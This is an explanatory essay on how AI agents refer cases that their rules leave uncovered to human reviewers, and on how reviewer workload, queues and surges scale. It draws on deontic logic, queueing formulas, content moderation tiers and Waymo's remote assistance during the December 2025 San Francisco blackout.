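# Referring cases that the rules do not cover to human decision-makers, and the limits of doing so at scale

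## What it means to refer an uncovered case to a human

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out the many steps of a task, such as sending messages, placing orders, editing files or steering a car. The people who deploy an agent usually give it explicit rules, but sooner or later it meets a case that the rules do not settle. The agent can then stop and ask a person to decide. This request is a *referral*, and the person is the *reviewer*. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do, agents bring people policy conflicts and judgements that someone must take responsibility for, as well as more mundane requests for credentials or missing facts. None of the systems it examined had a general protocol for recruiting people to do this work, ranking the requests and checking the results across institutions.

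### Norms and the cases they miss

A *norm* is an explicit rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) describes each norm as a pair made up of the conditions under which it applies and an obligation, prohibition or permission. A large number of these pairs makes up a normative system, and the full set that an agent works under is its *norm base*. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) works through a norm base for an assistive robot and turns the rules into guardrails, which are software checks that constrain the robot while it runs. The rules can have defeaters, which are stated exceptions. For instance, a rule that depends on assent needs an exception for an unresponsive person, who cannot give it.

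An *uncovered case* is a situation for which the norm base gives no answer, contradictory answers, or an answer its writers clearly would not have wanted.

Silence is the simplest of these. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that organises a university seminar series by email under written policies. In their walkthrough, an invited professor asks whether she can speak over Zoom, and no policy mentions remote talks.

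*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) formally defines conflict between norms. It represents a norm as ⟨A, B, C, D⟩, where A is the agent who holds it, B is the behaviour, C is the context, and D is a status (obligatory, optional or impermissible). Two norms conflict in a context when some behaviour falls under both and their statuses are inconsistent. For example, if you must help your sister but must not help her cook, the norms conflict when she wants help cooking.

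*Non-Application and Justified Violation of Norms* (García Yzaguirre, 2023) retells a famous example of the unwanted result. A law in Bologna threatened severe punishment for whoever drew blood in the streets. A barber accidentally cut a customer's pimple, and blood splashed onto the street. The wording of the law covers him completely. *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin* (Guastini, 2008) calls this situation an "axiological gap", in which the case has a solution, but a bad one, because the lawmaker overlooked a distinction. This kind of case is probably the hardest for a program to spot, because it looks the same as a correct application of a rule, whereas silence and conflict show up in the norm base as no matching rule or two matching rules.

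A purchasing agent at a food company must get three quotes before placing any order above a set sum. On a Saturday night the cooling pump of a cold store fails, and only one supplier can deliver a replacement before the stock spoils. Read literally, the rule forbids the order, which hardly anyone who wrote it would have wanted, so the case resembles that of the Bologna barber. If a second rule requires the agent to keep the cold store running, the two rules conflict. A manager who thinks the quote rule was only ever about planned purchases would conclude that the rules do not cover emergencies. Guastini holds that, in general, whether a gap is a missing rule or a bad one depends on how the interpreter reads the text. For the agent, recognising that it should not simply carry on matters more than classifying the gap.

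### A referral from start to finish

A referral begins with a *trigger*, the condition that makes the agent stop and ask. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has the agent ask when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action would be irreversible, or when it has looped or run out of reasoning steps. None of these conditions depends on whether the norms cover the case. In the pump example, the agent can be very confident in its next action, which is to wait for two more quotes. Waiting is not normally classed as irreversible, although it could spoil stock that cannot be recovered. Only the step limit would eventually trigger a referral, perhaps hours too late.

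Long and colleagues test for coverage directly, using a detector that asks a language model whether an incoming message falls outside the existing policies. The model judged 93% of 100 test scenarios correctly when given the policies and a few worked examples, 88% with only the examples, and 79% with neither. Accuracy counts missed gaps and false alarms together, so these figures don't show how many gaps the model missed. That number matters because a gap the agent fails to notice never reaches a human reviewer.

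Once the trigger fires, the agent assembles a *handoff package*, the information that travels with the question. In *A2H*, the package contains the reason for the request, the context and the input the agent needs. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, recommends a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. For the pump, the package contains the quote rule, the one offer and its price, the suppliers the agent has already tried, the hours left before the stock spoils, and a question simple enough for a tired person to answer: "May I order on a single quote?"

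The package then joins a queue. How long it waits depends on the *referral rate* (the share of decisions that agents refer), the reviewers' *utilisation* (the share of their working time that cases take up), and whether other agents are referring cases at the same moment. A regional power cut that stops pumps in many cold stores would produce a *surge*, in which one event causes many referrals at once.

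The *fallback action* is what the agent does, even if that is nothing, while it waits for an answer or if none comes. The purchasing agent might ask the supplier to hold the pump and keep looking for other offers. AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the agent falls back to a safe default. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, lets an agent ask a narrow question with a deadline, a limited set of answers, and a default in case nobody replies. The choice of default matters because, if the purchasing agent's default is not to order and nobody replies in time, the company follows its rule but loses its stock.

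The reviewer, here the duty manager, reads the package and can approve the request, refuse it, attach a condition (order the pump, but get two more quotes for the installation), or pass the question to someone more senior. Passing a referral to a higher tier of reviewers is called *escalation*. Shahid and colleagues insist that the system must distinguish a principled "I should not decide this" from a timeout or a failure. This makes sense for reviewers as well as agents, because a manager who declines to decide calls for a different next step than one who has not responded.

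Then the agent acts on the answer, and the system keeps a record. AWS wants the record to include the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time for every decision. In the seminar example, the organiser types that Zoom is allowed, the agent drafts a reply for him to check, and the system records the answer as a policy so that he isn't interrupted again when another speaker asks about Zoom.

### Approval and monitoring

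People often discuss referral together with two other arrangements that pair a person with an agent. One is approval, in which the agent needs a person's consent before every action of a listed type. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that need explicit consent. The sorting does not depend on whether the norms cover the case. A purchasing agent that needs a signature for every large order will send its manager many ordinary orders with three quotes attached, and the pump order will be somewhere among them.

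Designs often blur the line between approval and escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) first lists them separately, with approval gates for irreversible actions and escalation for low confidence, tasks outside the agent's scope and safety rules. Its decision rule then joins the two with "or": escalate if the estimated probability of success is below a threshold, or the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's budget. A company that counted escalations under this rule would learn little about how often its norms did not cover a case.

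AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, or *routine approval*, in which the reviewer approves without examining the case. Findings about approval prompts apply only partly to referral, because most prompts concern ordinary cases that should be approved anyway. A reviewer who seldom gets a question, and knows that each one concerns a case the rules do not cover, may well behave differently, though how differently is an empirical question.

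Referral differs from continuous monitoring, in which a person watches the agent and decides when to step in. In a referral, the agent decides when to ask, and the reviewer may know nothing of its work until then. Monitoring can therefore catch a gap in the rules that the agent has missed, but it requires somebody's constant attention.

### Remote assistance and content moderation

One form of referral, *remote assistance* for driverless vehicles, is now an everyday job. A distant person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving that person controls the vehicle. According to an inquiry by US Senator Markey's office, operators step in when the automated system cannot proceed or is unsure how to, and they generally do not steer. *Fleet response* (2024), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compares the arrangement to phoning a friend, and Waymo's *Advice, not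 control* (2026) says that the vehicle starts the exchange and may reject the advice. In the purchasing case, by contrast, the manager's answer is a permission, and the agent should not overrule a refusal. When the vehicle cannot safely continue, its fallback is to seek a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stopped state. Some requests for help do not concern an uncovered case in the strict sense. For example, the traffic rules may cover lane closures, but the vehicle may be unable to determine whether the lane ahead is closed.

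Content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules on what users post, has the more elaborate system of tiers. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes the sequence for Facebook and Instagram. Software finds and removes much of the violating material. Posts that it misses or that need more input go to human reviewers, who can escalate them to subject-matter experts on the operations and policy teams. Much of this work is applying settled rules to facts that need context, such as whether a remark between two people is bullying or a joke. But a word that is hate speech from one user and self-empowerment from another can quickly turn a question of fact into a question about what the rule is for. Moderation is useful evidence because people and software apply the same written rules to a large volume of posts, and reviewers at different ranks have different powers.

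### Why ask a person at all

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why better drafting will not eliminate uncovered cases. General words have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly fit some cases and leave others in doubt. Rule-makers also cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their own aims are partly unsettled. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, because that question never came up. When it does, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the council's aim more definite.

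*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. If Fuller is right, a rule can cause trouble even when its wording is clear. For example, a purchasing agent can be certain what "three quotes" means and still be wrong to insist on them.

This shows that somebody must choose, but not that the agent must consult a person beforehand. Hart himself describes law that works differently. Under the duty of reasonable care, individuals weigh the competing considerations themselves, and a court corrects them afterwards. The food company could likewise tell its agent to buy what is reasonable in an emergency, then audit the purchase on Monday. The case for referral therefore needs further claims about what a person adds, and each depends on a reviewer being available before the decision is due.

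The usual first argument for referral is that people are better than the agent at judging what a rule is for. This assumes that the reviewer is informed, but on a Saturday night the manager knows little more than what is in the handoff package. It also assumes that the agent is the worse judge, which is less obvious than it used to be, because a capable model that has the whole procurement manual may explain the purpose of the quote rule as well as the manager can. Part of the argument still holds because of Hart's second handicap, which is that rule-makers may not have settled their aim. When they haven't, the rule has no purpose for even a clever reader to find, and the company has to decide what it wants.

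That points to authority, which seems the stronger reason for referral. García Yzaguirre, drawing on Schauer, describes the dilemma of a judge who must either treat rules as firm and accept some bad results, or decide every case by the underlying reasons and give up having rules. Referral lets the company divide the work. The agent treats the quote rule as firm, and a person with the power to waive it considers the exceptions. Meta has a similar division. *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content rulings, describes a "spirit of the policy" allowance for cases where a strict reading defeats a rule's purpose. Only internal teams may grant it, on escalation; ordinary moderators may not. This arrangement works only if the reviewer is entitled to decide. A night-shift clerk who can answer messages but cannot waive the quote rule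 only adds a delay. Referral also passes the dilemma to the reviewer rather than resolving it, since a manager who waives the rule whenever an agent asks has in effect repealed it.

Another reason to refer a case is accountability, since a named person will have approved the order if it turns out badly. This requires the reviewer to be attentive. Shahid and colleagues provide for signed approvals that an auditor can replay years later, but they acknowledge that their protocol cannot prevent a human from approving without reading. A signature proves that somebody accepted responsibility, but it is much weaker evidence that anybody exercised judgement, so a company could easily have someone to blame without making better decisions.

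Finally, a referral can improve the rules. The Zoom answer became a policy, and in the make-up case the Oversight Board recommended that Meta write child marriage explicitly into its ban on forced marriage. Meta thought its rule did not cover the video and removed it under the spirit of the policy, whereas the Board thought the existing ban on facilitating forced marriage, properly read, already covered it. Even experts with time to deliberate can therefore disagree about whether a gap exists, which is a reason for care before one reviewer's answer binds every later case. Shahid and colleagues similarly write that repeated corrections to agents' work may reveal a missing rule, but that the people who make them can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. Improving the rules therefore requires more of the reviewer than the other claims do. The duty manager may be entitled to buy one pump on one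 quote but not to rewrite the purchasing policy.

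## How the reviewers' load grows with the number of agents

The duty manager at the food company answers questions from one purchasing agent. A company that runs thousands of agents needs a team of reviewers, and the size of the team depends first on how much work the agents send it. Four numbers multiply together:

*reviewer time per day = agents × decisions per agent per day × referral rate × time per case*

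Suppose 10,000 agents each make 200 decisions a day and refer 0.1% of them, and a reviewer spends six minutes on each case. The agents refer 2,000 of their two million daily decisions, and reviewing them takes 200 hours. Twenty-five people on eight-hour shifts could do this if they never paused between cases, or about 31 if they spent 80% of their shifts reviewing. Each agent needs an average of only 72 seconds of human attention a day.

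The referral rate is the most worrying of these numbers because the company will often learn it only after deployment, whereas it decides how many agents to run and can time its reviewers. A rate of 1% instead of 0.1% raises the number of reviewers needed from 25 to 250. False alarms could easily cause such an increase. Suppose one decision in a thousand is an uncovered case, and the agents catch all of these but also refer 1% of their ordinary decisions by mistake. The reviewers then receive 19,980 needless cases as well as the 2,000 real ones, and their load rises from 200 hours a day to almost 2,200. The detector that Long and colleagues built for seminar emails misjudged 7% of its test scenarios. Someone organising a single seminar series can tolerate that, but at two million decisions a day, a false-alarm rate of even a small fraction of 7% would overwhelm the team.

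If the other three numbers stay fixed, the reviewer-hours needed grow in proportion to the number of agents. A company that doubles its agents and wants to keep the same team must halve the referral rate or the time per case. The referral rate may well fall as the company turns reviewers' answers into rules for all its agents, but it can also rise with the number of agents.

### Cases that arise between agents

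Some uncovered cases arise only when two agents interact. For example, a buyer's agent may have a rule never to pay before delivery, and a seller's agent a rule never to deliver before payment. Each norm base is fine by itself, but together they block the sale.

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 agents and 49,995,000 for 10,000. If one pair in a thousand produces an uncovered case each day, and each case takes six minutes to review, 100 agents create about five cases and half an hour of work a day, while 10,000 agents create about 50,000 cases and 5,000 hours of work. The load grows about ten-thousandfold when the number of agents grows a hundredfold because each agent's referral rate in the formula also rises in proportion to the number of other agents it can encounter.

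This depends on every agent being able to meet every other. If each of the 10,000 agents deals with only 20 regular partners, there are 100,000 pairs and about 100 cases a day, and the load grows linearly again. Driverless taxis are somewhere in between, since a car meets only the cars near it. If a company expands into new cities with the same number of cars per street, encounters between its cars should grow roughly linearly with the fleet, but if it puts all the new cars on the same streets, encounters grow more like the square of the fleet. Even then, the reviewers' load need not grow as fast, because one good answer to the payment deadlock could settle it for thousands of pairs.

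### Queues and spare reviewers

How long an agent waits depends on when cases arrive as well as on the total number of reviewer-hours. Cases arrive irregularly, so a team with enough hours for the day's cases will sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes have a queue. Call centres estimate these waits with a formula called Erlang C, which *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies to remote operators of driverless vehicles.

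Let *A* be the number of cases arriving per hour divided by the number that one reviewer can finish per hour. This is also the average number of reviewers who are busy. Let *N* be the number of reviewers on duty. The chance that a new case has to wait is

*P* = *W* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

and the mean wait, counting the cases that do not wait at all, is *P* × (time per case)/(*N* − *A*). The formula assumes that cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that no agent gives up waiting, and that handling times vary in a particular way, with many short cases and a few long ones.

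If 100 cases arrive each hour and each takes six minutes, one reviewer can finish ten an hour, so the average load, *A*, is 10. With 12 reviewers, utilisation is 83%, and the formula gives a 45% chance of waiting and a mean wait of about 1.35 minutes. With 11, the chance of waiting rises to 68% and the mean wait triples to about 4.1 minutes. With ten, the number of reviewers equals the average load, and the queue has no stable length. The wait is so sensitive because it depends on the spare capacity, *N* − *A*, which halves when the number of reviewers falls from 12 to 11.

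A large team needs proportionally fewer spare reviewers than a small one, because random peaks in one stream of cases tend to coincide with lulls in another. Suppose ten teams of 12, each receiving 100 cases an hour, merge into one pool that receives 1,000. The pool needs only 106 reviewers, instead of 120, to keep the chance of waiting at about 45%, and the mean wait drops to about 27 seconds. As a rule of thumb, the number of spare reviewers grows with the square root of the load, so a load ten times as large needs only about three times as many spares. This favours referral at scale, since a company's thousandth agent takes slightly less reviewer time to support than its tenth, provided that the agents' questions are unrelated.

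Pooling saves reviewers but leaves less room for an increase in cases. The pool of 106 has six spare reviewers for a load of 100, so an increase of more than 6% overwhelms it, whereas the small team of 12 could absorb almost 20%. The pool can operate with so few spare reviewers only because the formula assumes that the ten streams will not all rise together.

### Surges

Events that affect many agents at once break that assumption. The team of 12 from the earlier example can finish 120 cases an hour. If arrivals triple to 300 for one hour, 180 cases have piled up by the end of it. Arrivals then return to 100 an hour, but the team reduces the backlog by only 20 cases an hour, so clearing it takes nine hours. Over the ten hours, the average case waits about 45 minutes instead of just over one minute.

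The pool of 106 takes longer to recover if all ten streams triple for an hour. A backlog of 1,940 cases builds up, and the pool reduces it by only 60 cases an hour, so clearing it takes more than 32 hours. If only one of the ten streams triples, the pool clears its backlog in less than two and a half hours, compared with nine for a separate team. Pooling therefore protects against a surge in one stream, but a company that uses it to cut spare staff becomes more exposed to a surge in all of them. The company could instead staff for the surge, but the team of 12 would then need more than 30 people, who would be idle two-thirds of the time on a normal day.

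Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how staffing changes when cases arrive in batches. They were considering a design called look-ahead assistance. As a driverless car approaches a situation it is unsure about, the system simulates many ways the next moments could go and sends each simulated scene to a different remote operator. When the real situation arrives, the car already has human advice for something close to it. Each request therefore creates a batch of tasks, and larger batches make the car safer because they cover more possible futures.

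They found that the required staff grows less than linearly with the rate at which batches arrive, because of the same pooling effect. They calculated that Los Angeles needs only about 1.8 times as many operators as Minneapolis, although drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles a year. The required staff grows linearly with the size of the batches, so batches twice as large need twice the staff.

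In the example of 100 cases an hour, if cases arrive singly and independently, the number of reviewers needed at a given moment averages ten, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swings around the average) of about three. If they arrive in ten batches of ten, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation rises to more than seven. A manager who looked only at hourly totals would miss the difference and hire too few people. Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as just a higher arrival rate always leads to understaffing.

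Their batches come from a single car, so the result may not apply to an event that makes hundreds of cars ask at once. But it suggests that a rapid enough burst of separate requests may behave like a batch. An event such as a power cut affects some share of all the agents in a place, so the burst grows in proportion to their number. If the burst does behave like a batch, the staff needed to absorb it grows in the same proportion, and a larger pool needs fewer reviewers per agent only on ordinary days.

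Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. By his figures, each vehicle would need five minutes of help about once every 397 hours, so only about 2,400 operators would be busy at an average moment. He then considers an extreme case in which the authorities lock down a city, as they did in Boston in 2013 during the search for the marathon bomber, and the automated cars stop working while their passengers have no way to drive them. Boston alone would have about 147,000 vehicles on the road, each needing its own remote driver. This example overstates the danger for remote assistance, because driving a car takes much longer than answering a question, but it shows that average demand can be a poor guide to peak demand.

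Both calculations use 2018 test data that companies reported to California on how often their vehicles *disengaged*, meaning that the automated system stopped driving and a person had to take over. Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,154 miles, and Cruise reported one per 5,205. The technology has changed since then, and a disengagement is not the same as a request for advice.

### What Waymo's staffing figures show

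Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for about every 43 vehicles in its fleet of 3,000. Each week the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. The count includes a team that handles collisions and talks to emergency services, so fewer than 70 were answering ordinary questions.

These figures give only an upper limit on the referral rate. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If they were always busy and each request took one minute, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week, or one for every six miles driven. If each request took six minutes, the limit would be one every 34 miles. The true rate must be lower, because a team that is always busy has endless queues.

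At the other end, if cars asked for help as rarely as they disengaged in 2018, about once in 11,000 miles, four million miles a week would produce about 360 requests, or one every 28 minutes for the whole company. Waymo is unlikely to keep 70 people on duty for that. Its cars almost certainly ask for advice much more often than the old test cars disengaged, because a car can ask for advice and still keep control. Staffing estimates based on disengagements are therefore probably too low. But the published numbers leave a nearly two-thousandfold gap between one request in six miles and one in 11,000.

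*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it questioned (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. So for the most developed form of referral in daily use, outsiders know the number of agents and, in Waymo's case, the number of reviewers, but not how often cases are referred or how long each one takes.

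The inquiry also found that half of Waymo's assistants work overseas. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, the company has four assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If the four centres share one queue, Waymo gets the benefits of a large pool, and during a blackout in one city, the cars there can draw on assistants who would otherwise serve other cities.

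*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A Reuters summary, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026), adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Neither gives a new number of assistants. At the February ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 on duty. If requests stay independent, pooling and better software should reduce this number, perhaps by a lot. This estimate does not show whether 470 people could handle a bad evening in one large city, which Waymo has already had once.

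### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars have a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and waits for the reply. The rule therefore probably covered most of the cases behind these requests, but the requests still added to the queue just as uncovered cases would.

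Waymo (2026) gives its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and assistants took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

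Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later described the same progression to city supervisors. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said that the cars coped at first, but that the scale of the blackout and the cars' cautious approach to fully dark signals became a problem as the outage continued into the evening.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per vehicle, that lasted two minutes or longer and that the state counts as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. In its summary of a later hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to confuse stops with vehicles.

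These numbers could overstate or understate the problem. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that some may reflect ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour. It also says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they usually managed. But the count has a two-minute threshold and leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocks an intersection for three minutes counts the same as one that blocks it for 40.

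The city gives its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed jointly with the fire, police and emergency management departments. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It thinks more incidents went unreported because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes.

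Three incidents directly affected the fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it so that other units could get through.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on its way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
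- At 5:32 p.m. the department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo car then blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

The first of these happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain it. The other two happened during the surge, and at least the wait on the hotline is consistent with the company having no one left to answer.

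The hotline for emergency services was in effect a second queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

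Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The load formula supports at least part of this view. Asking for confirmation at a dark traffic light is a sensible precaution if it happens a few times a night. Waymo said that it had introduced the checks early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining them to match its current scale. With a larger fleet, the same rule produced an unmanageable load, even though no car behaved differently.

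Waymo has not published the number of requests, so it is hard to say how unmanageable the load was. If all 829 vehicles had requested help at the same moment, a worldwide staff of 70 would have had about 12 requests each. At one minute per request, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. The vehicles were not all in the area at once, which would shorten the wait, but each could send another request at the next dark intersection, and the assistants also had other cities to serve, which would lengthen it.

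### How waiting agents create new cases

On a street, a case that is waiting for review can create more cases, an effect the calculations so far have left out. A car that waits for advice in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle for the car behind it, which may then need advice about the obstacle. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, was struck by pictures from the blackout in which robotaxis blocked other robotaxis.

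Suppose that each case, while it waits, causes *b* new cases on average, and that these cause others at the same rate. One original case then produces 1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*) cases in total. If *b* is 0.1, the load rises by 11%. If *b* is 0.5, it doubles. The team of 12 reviewers, which can finish 120 cases an hour and receives 100 original ones, falls permanently behind once *b* exceeds one-sixth. *b* also grows with the wait, because a car that stands for ten minutes blocks more traffic than one that stands for ten seconds. A system can therefore run well for months while waits are short, then stay congested after a single disruption, even when the original cause is gone.

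No public data shows how large *b* was in San Francisco. There is some evidence of feedback. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, and a quarter of the 42 incidents involved several driverless vehicles. But a backlog would produce late reports even without feedback, as in the nine-hour example, and cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark intersections.

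People other than the company's reviewers sometimes have to deal with a car that is waiting for help. Each blocked ambulance led to calls to the hotline, and in at least 63 stops someone had to retrieve the vehicle. First responders moved cars in at least four incidents by the city's count, while Waymo knew of two. The load formula counts only the minutes of the company's own reviewers, so it leaves out all of this work. A company can therefore keep its reviewer costs down while people outside it do part of the work.

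Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also speculates that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would have. He has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. If six robotaxis stand in a row, advice to the last one is useless until the first one moves, so answering requests in the order they arrived can waste assistants' time when it is scarcest. To avoid this, the system has to identify which cars are blocking which, and Smith doubts that a design that treats every car as independent can do so.

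Software agents can block each other even when they don't share a physical space such as a street. While the purchasing agent waits for permission to buy the pump, a delivery agent may have a truck full of frozen fish and no rule for what to do with it. The delivery agent's referral joins the same queue, perhaps behind the pump request, whose approval would have resolved the delivery problem too.

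### What Waymo changed, and what it would not tell

At a conference held by the state regulator on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released the figures voluntarily but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

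The filing describes two technical changes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. Responding sooner matters because a backlog builds much faster than it clears. In the example with 12 reviewers, a company that ended the surge after ten minutes instead of an hour would have 30 waiting cases instead of 180 and clear them in an hour and a half instead of nine hours. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service.

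The second change lets Waymo mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there can then attribute dark traffic lights to the outage and request confirmation less often. This seems the better remedy, since one decision by the company replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones by its assistants, and it works equally well for 800 cars or 8,000. However, it covers only blackouts. An earthquake in San Francisco could combine dark traffic lights with gas leaks, blocked roads and evacuation routes that change by the hour, and the cars' requests would then be less alike. Smith also raises the possibility that an outage takes down wireless communication, in which case adding assistants would not help.

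On 2 March 2026 a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised, blamed the surge in requests for its slow replies to both cars and emergency services, and said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage for operational problems. City officials and the company agreed that first responders move disabled vehicles too often. But Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per vehicle, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the supervisors were not convinced the promised changes were enough.

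An earlier emergency had given them some reason for doubt. SFMTA recounts that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called the same hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the calls and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Six months later the company had the same problem on a larger scale.

The agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, likewise argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would be easy to check, but it would not account for many vehicles needing help at once. One assistant per 43 vehicles may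 be more than enough when the vehicles are spread over 15 cities and have unrelated problems, but far from enough when the same power outage stops a large share of them. A more useful test would measure how many vehicles one event could stop at the same time and how long the company would need to answer them all.

The number of cars is rising. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco area by September 2026. A blackout that affected all of them would involve at least 370 more cars than drove through the blackout in December 2025.

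## Tiers of reviewers and content moderation queues

A company that needs 250 reviewers will struggle to find that many people who know its rules well, and it may not want so many people to be able to waive them. Many organisations therefore arrange their reviewers in tiers. A large number of generalists settle the common cases and pass the exceptions to a few specialists, who may escalate the hardest ones.

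The economist Luis Garicano published a mathematical model of this arrangement in 2000, and Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extend it to AI. Let *F* be the share of cases that a worker can solve alone. In the time one worker needs for one case, *n* workers handle *n* cases and pass on *n*(1 − *F*) questions. Each question takes the specialist *h*, measured as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a case. The specialist is fully busy when *h* × *n* × (1 − *F*) = 1, so the number of workers that one specialist can serve is

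*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *F*)).

If *h* is 0.1 and workers cannot solve 2% of their cases, one specialist can serve 500 workers. If they cannot solve 4%, the number falls to 250. A manager who looked only at the first tier might think little of a drop in its success rate from 98% to 96%, but the company would need twice as many specialists.

The time per question matters just as much. If a worker spends six minutes on a case, an *h* of 0.1 gives the specialist 36 seconds per question, enough for a quick word with a colleague. A question about what a rule is for could easily take an hour, which would make *h* 10, outside the range Ide and Talamàs consider. One specialist could then serve only five workers, even if they passed on just 2% of their cases. These numbers also leave the specialist no spare time, but a real queue needs some.

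Garicano's model leaves out two features of content moderation that explain much of what goes wrong in it. First, a worker in the model always knows when she has failed, because an unsolved problem produces nothing, whereas a reviewer who misapplies a rule still produces a decision that looks like any other. Second, the model's specialists differ from its workers only in what they know, whereas in content moderation, as in many organisations, they also differ in what they are entitled to decide.

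### AI systems as workers and as specialists

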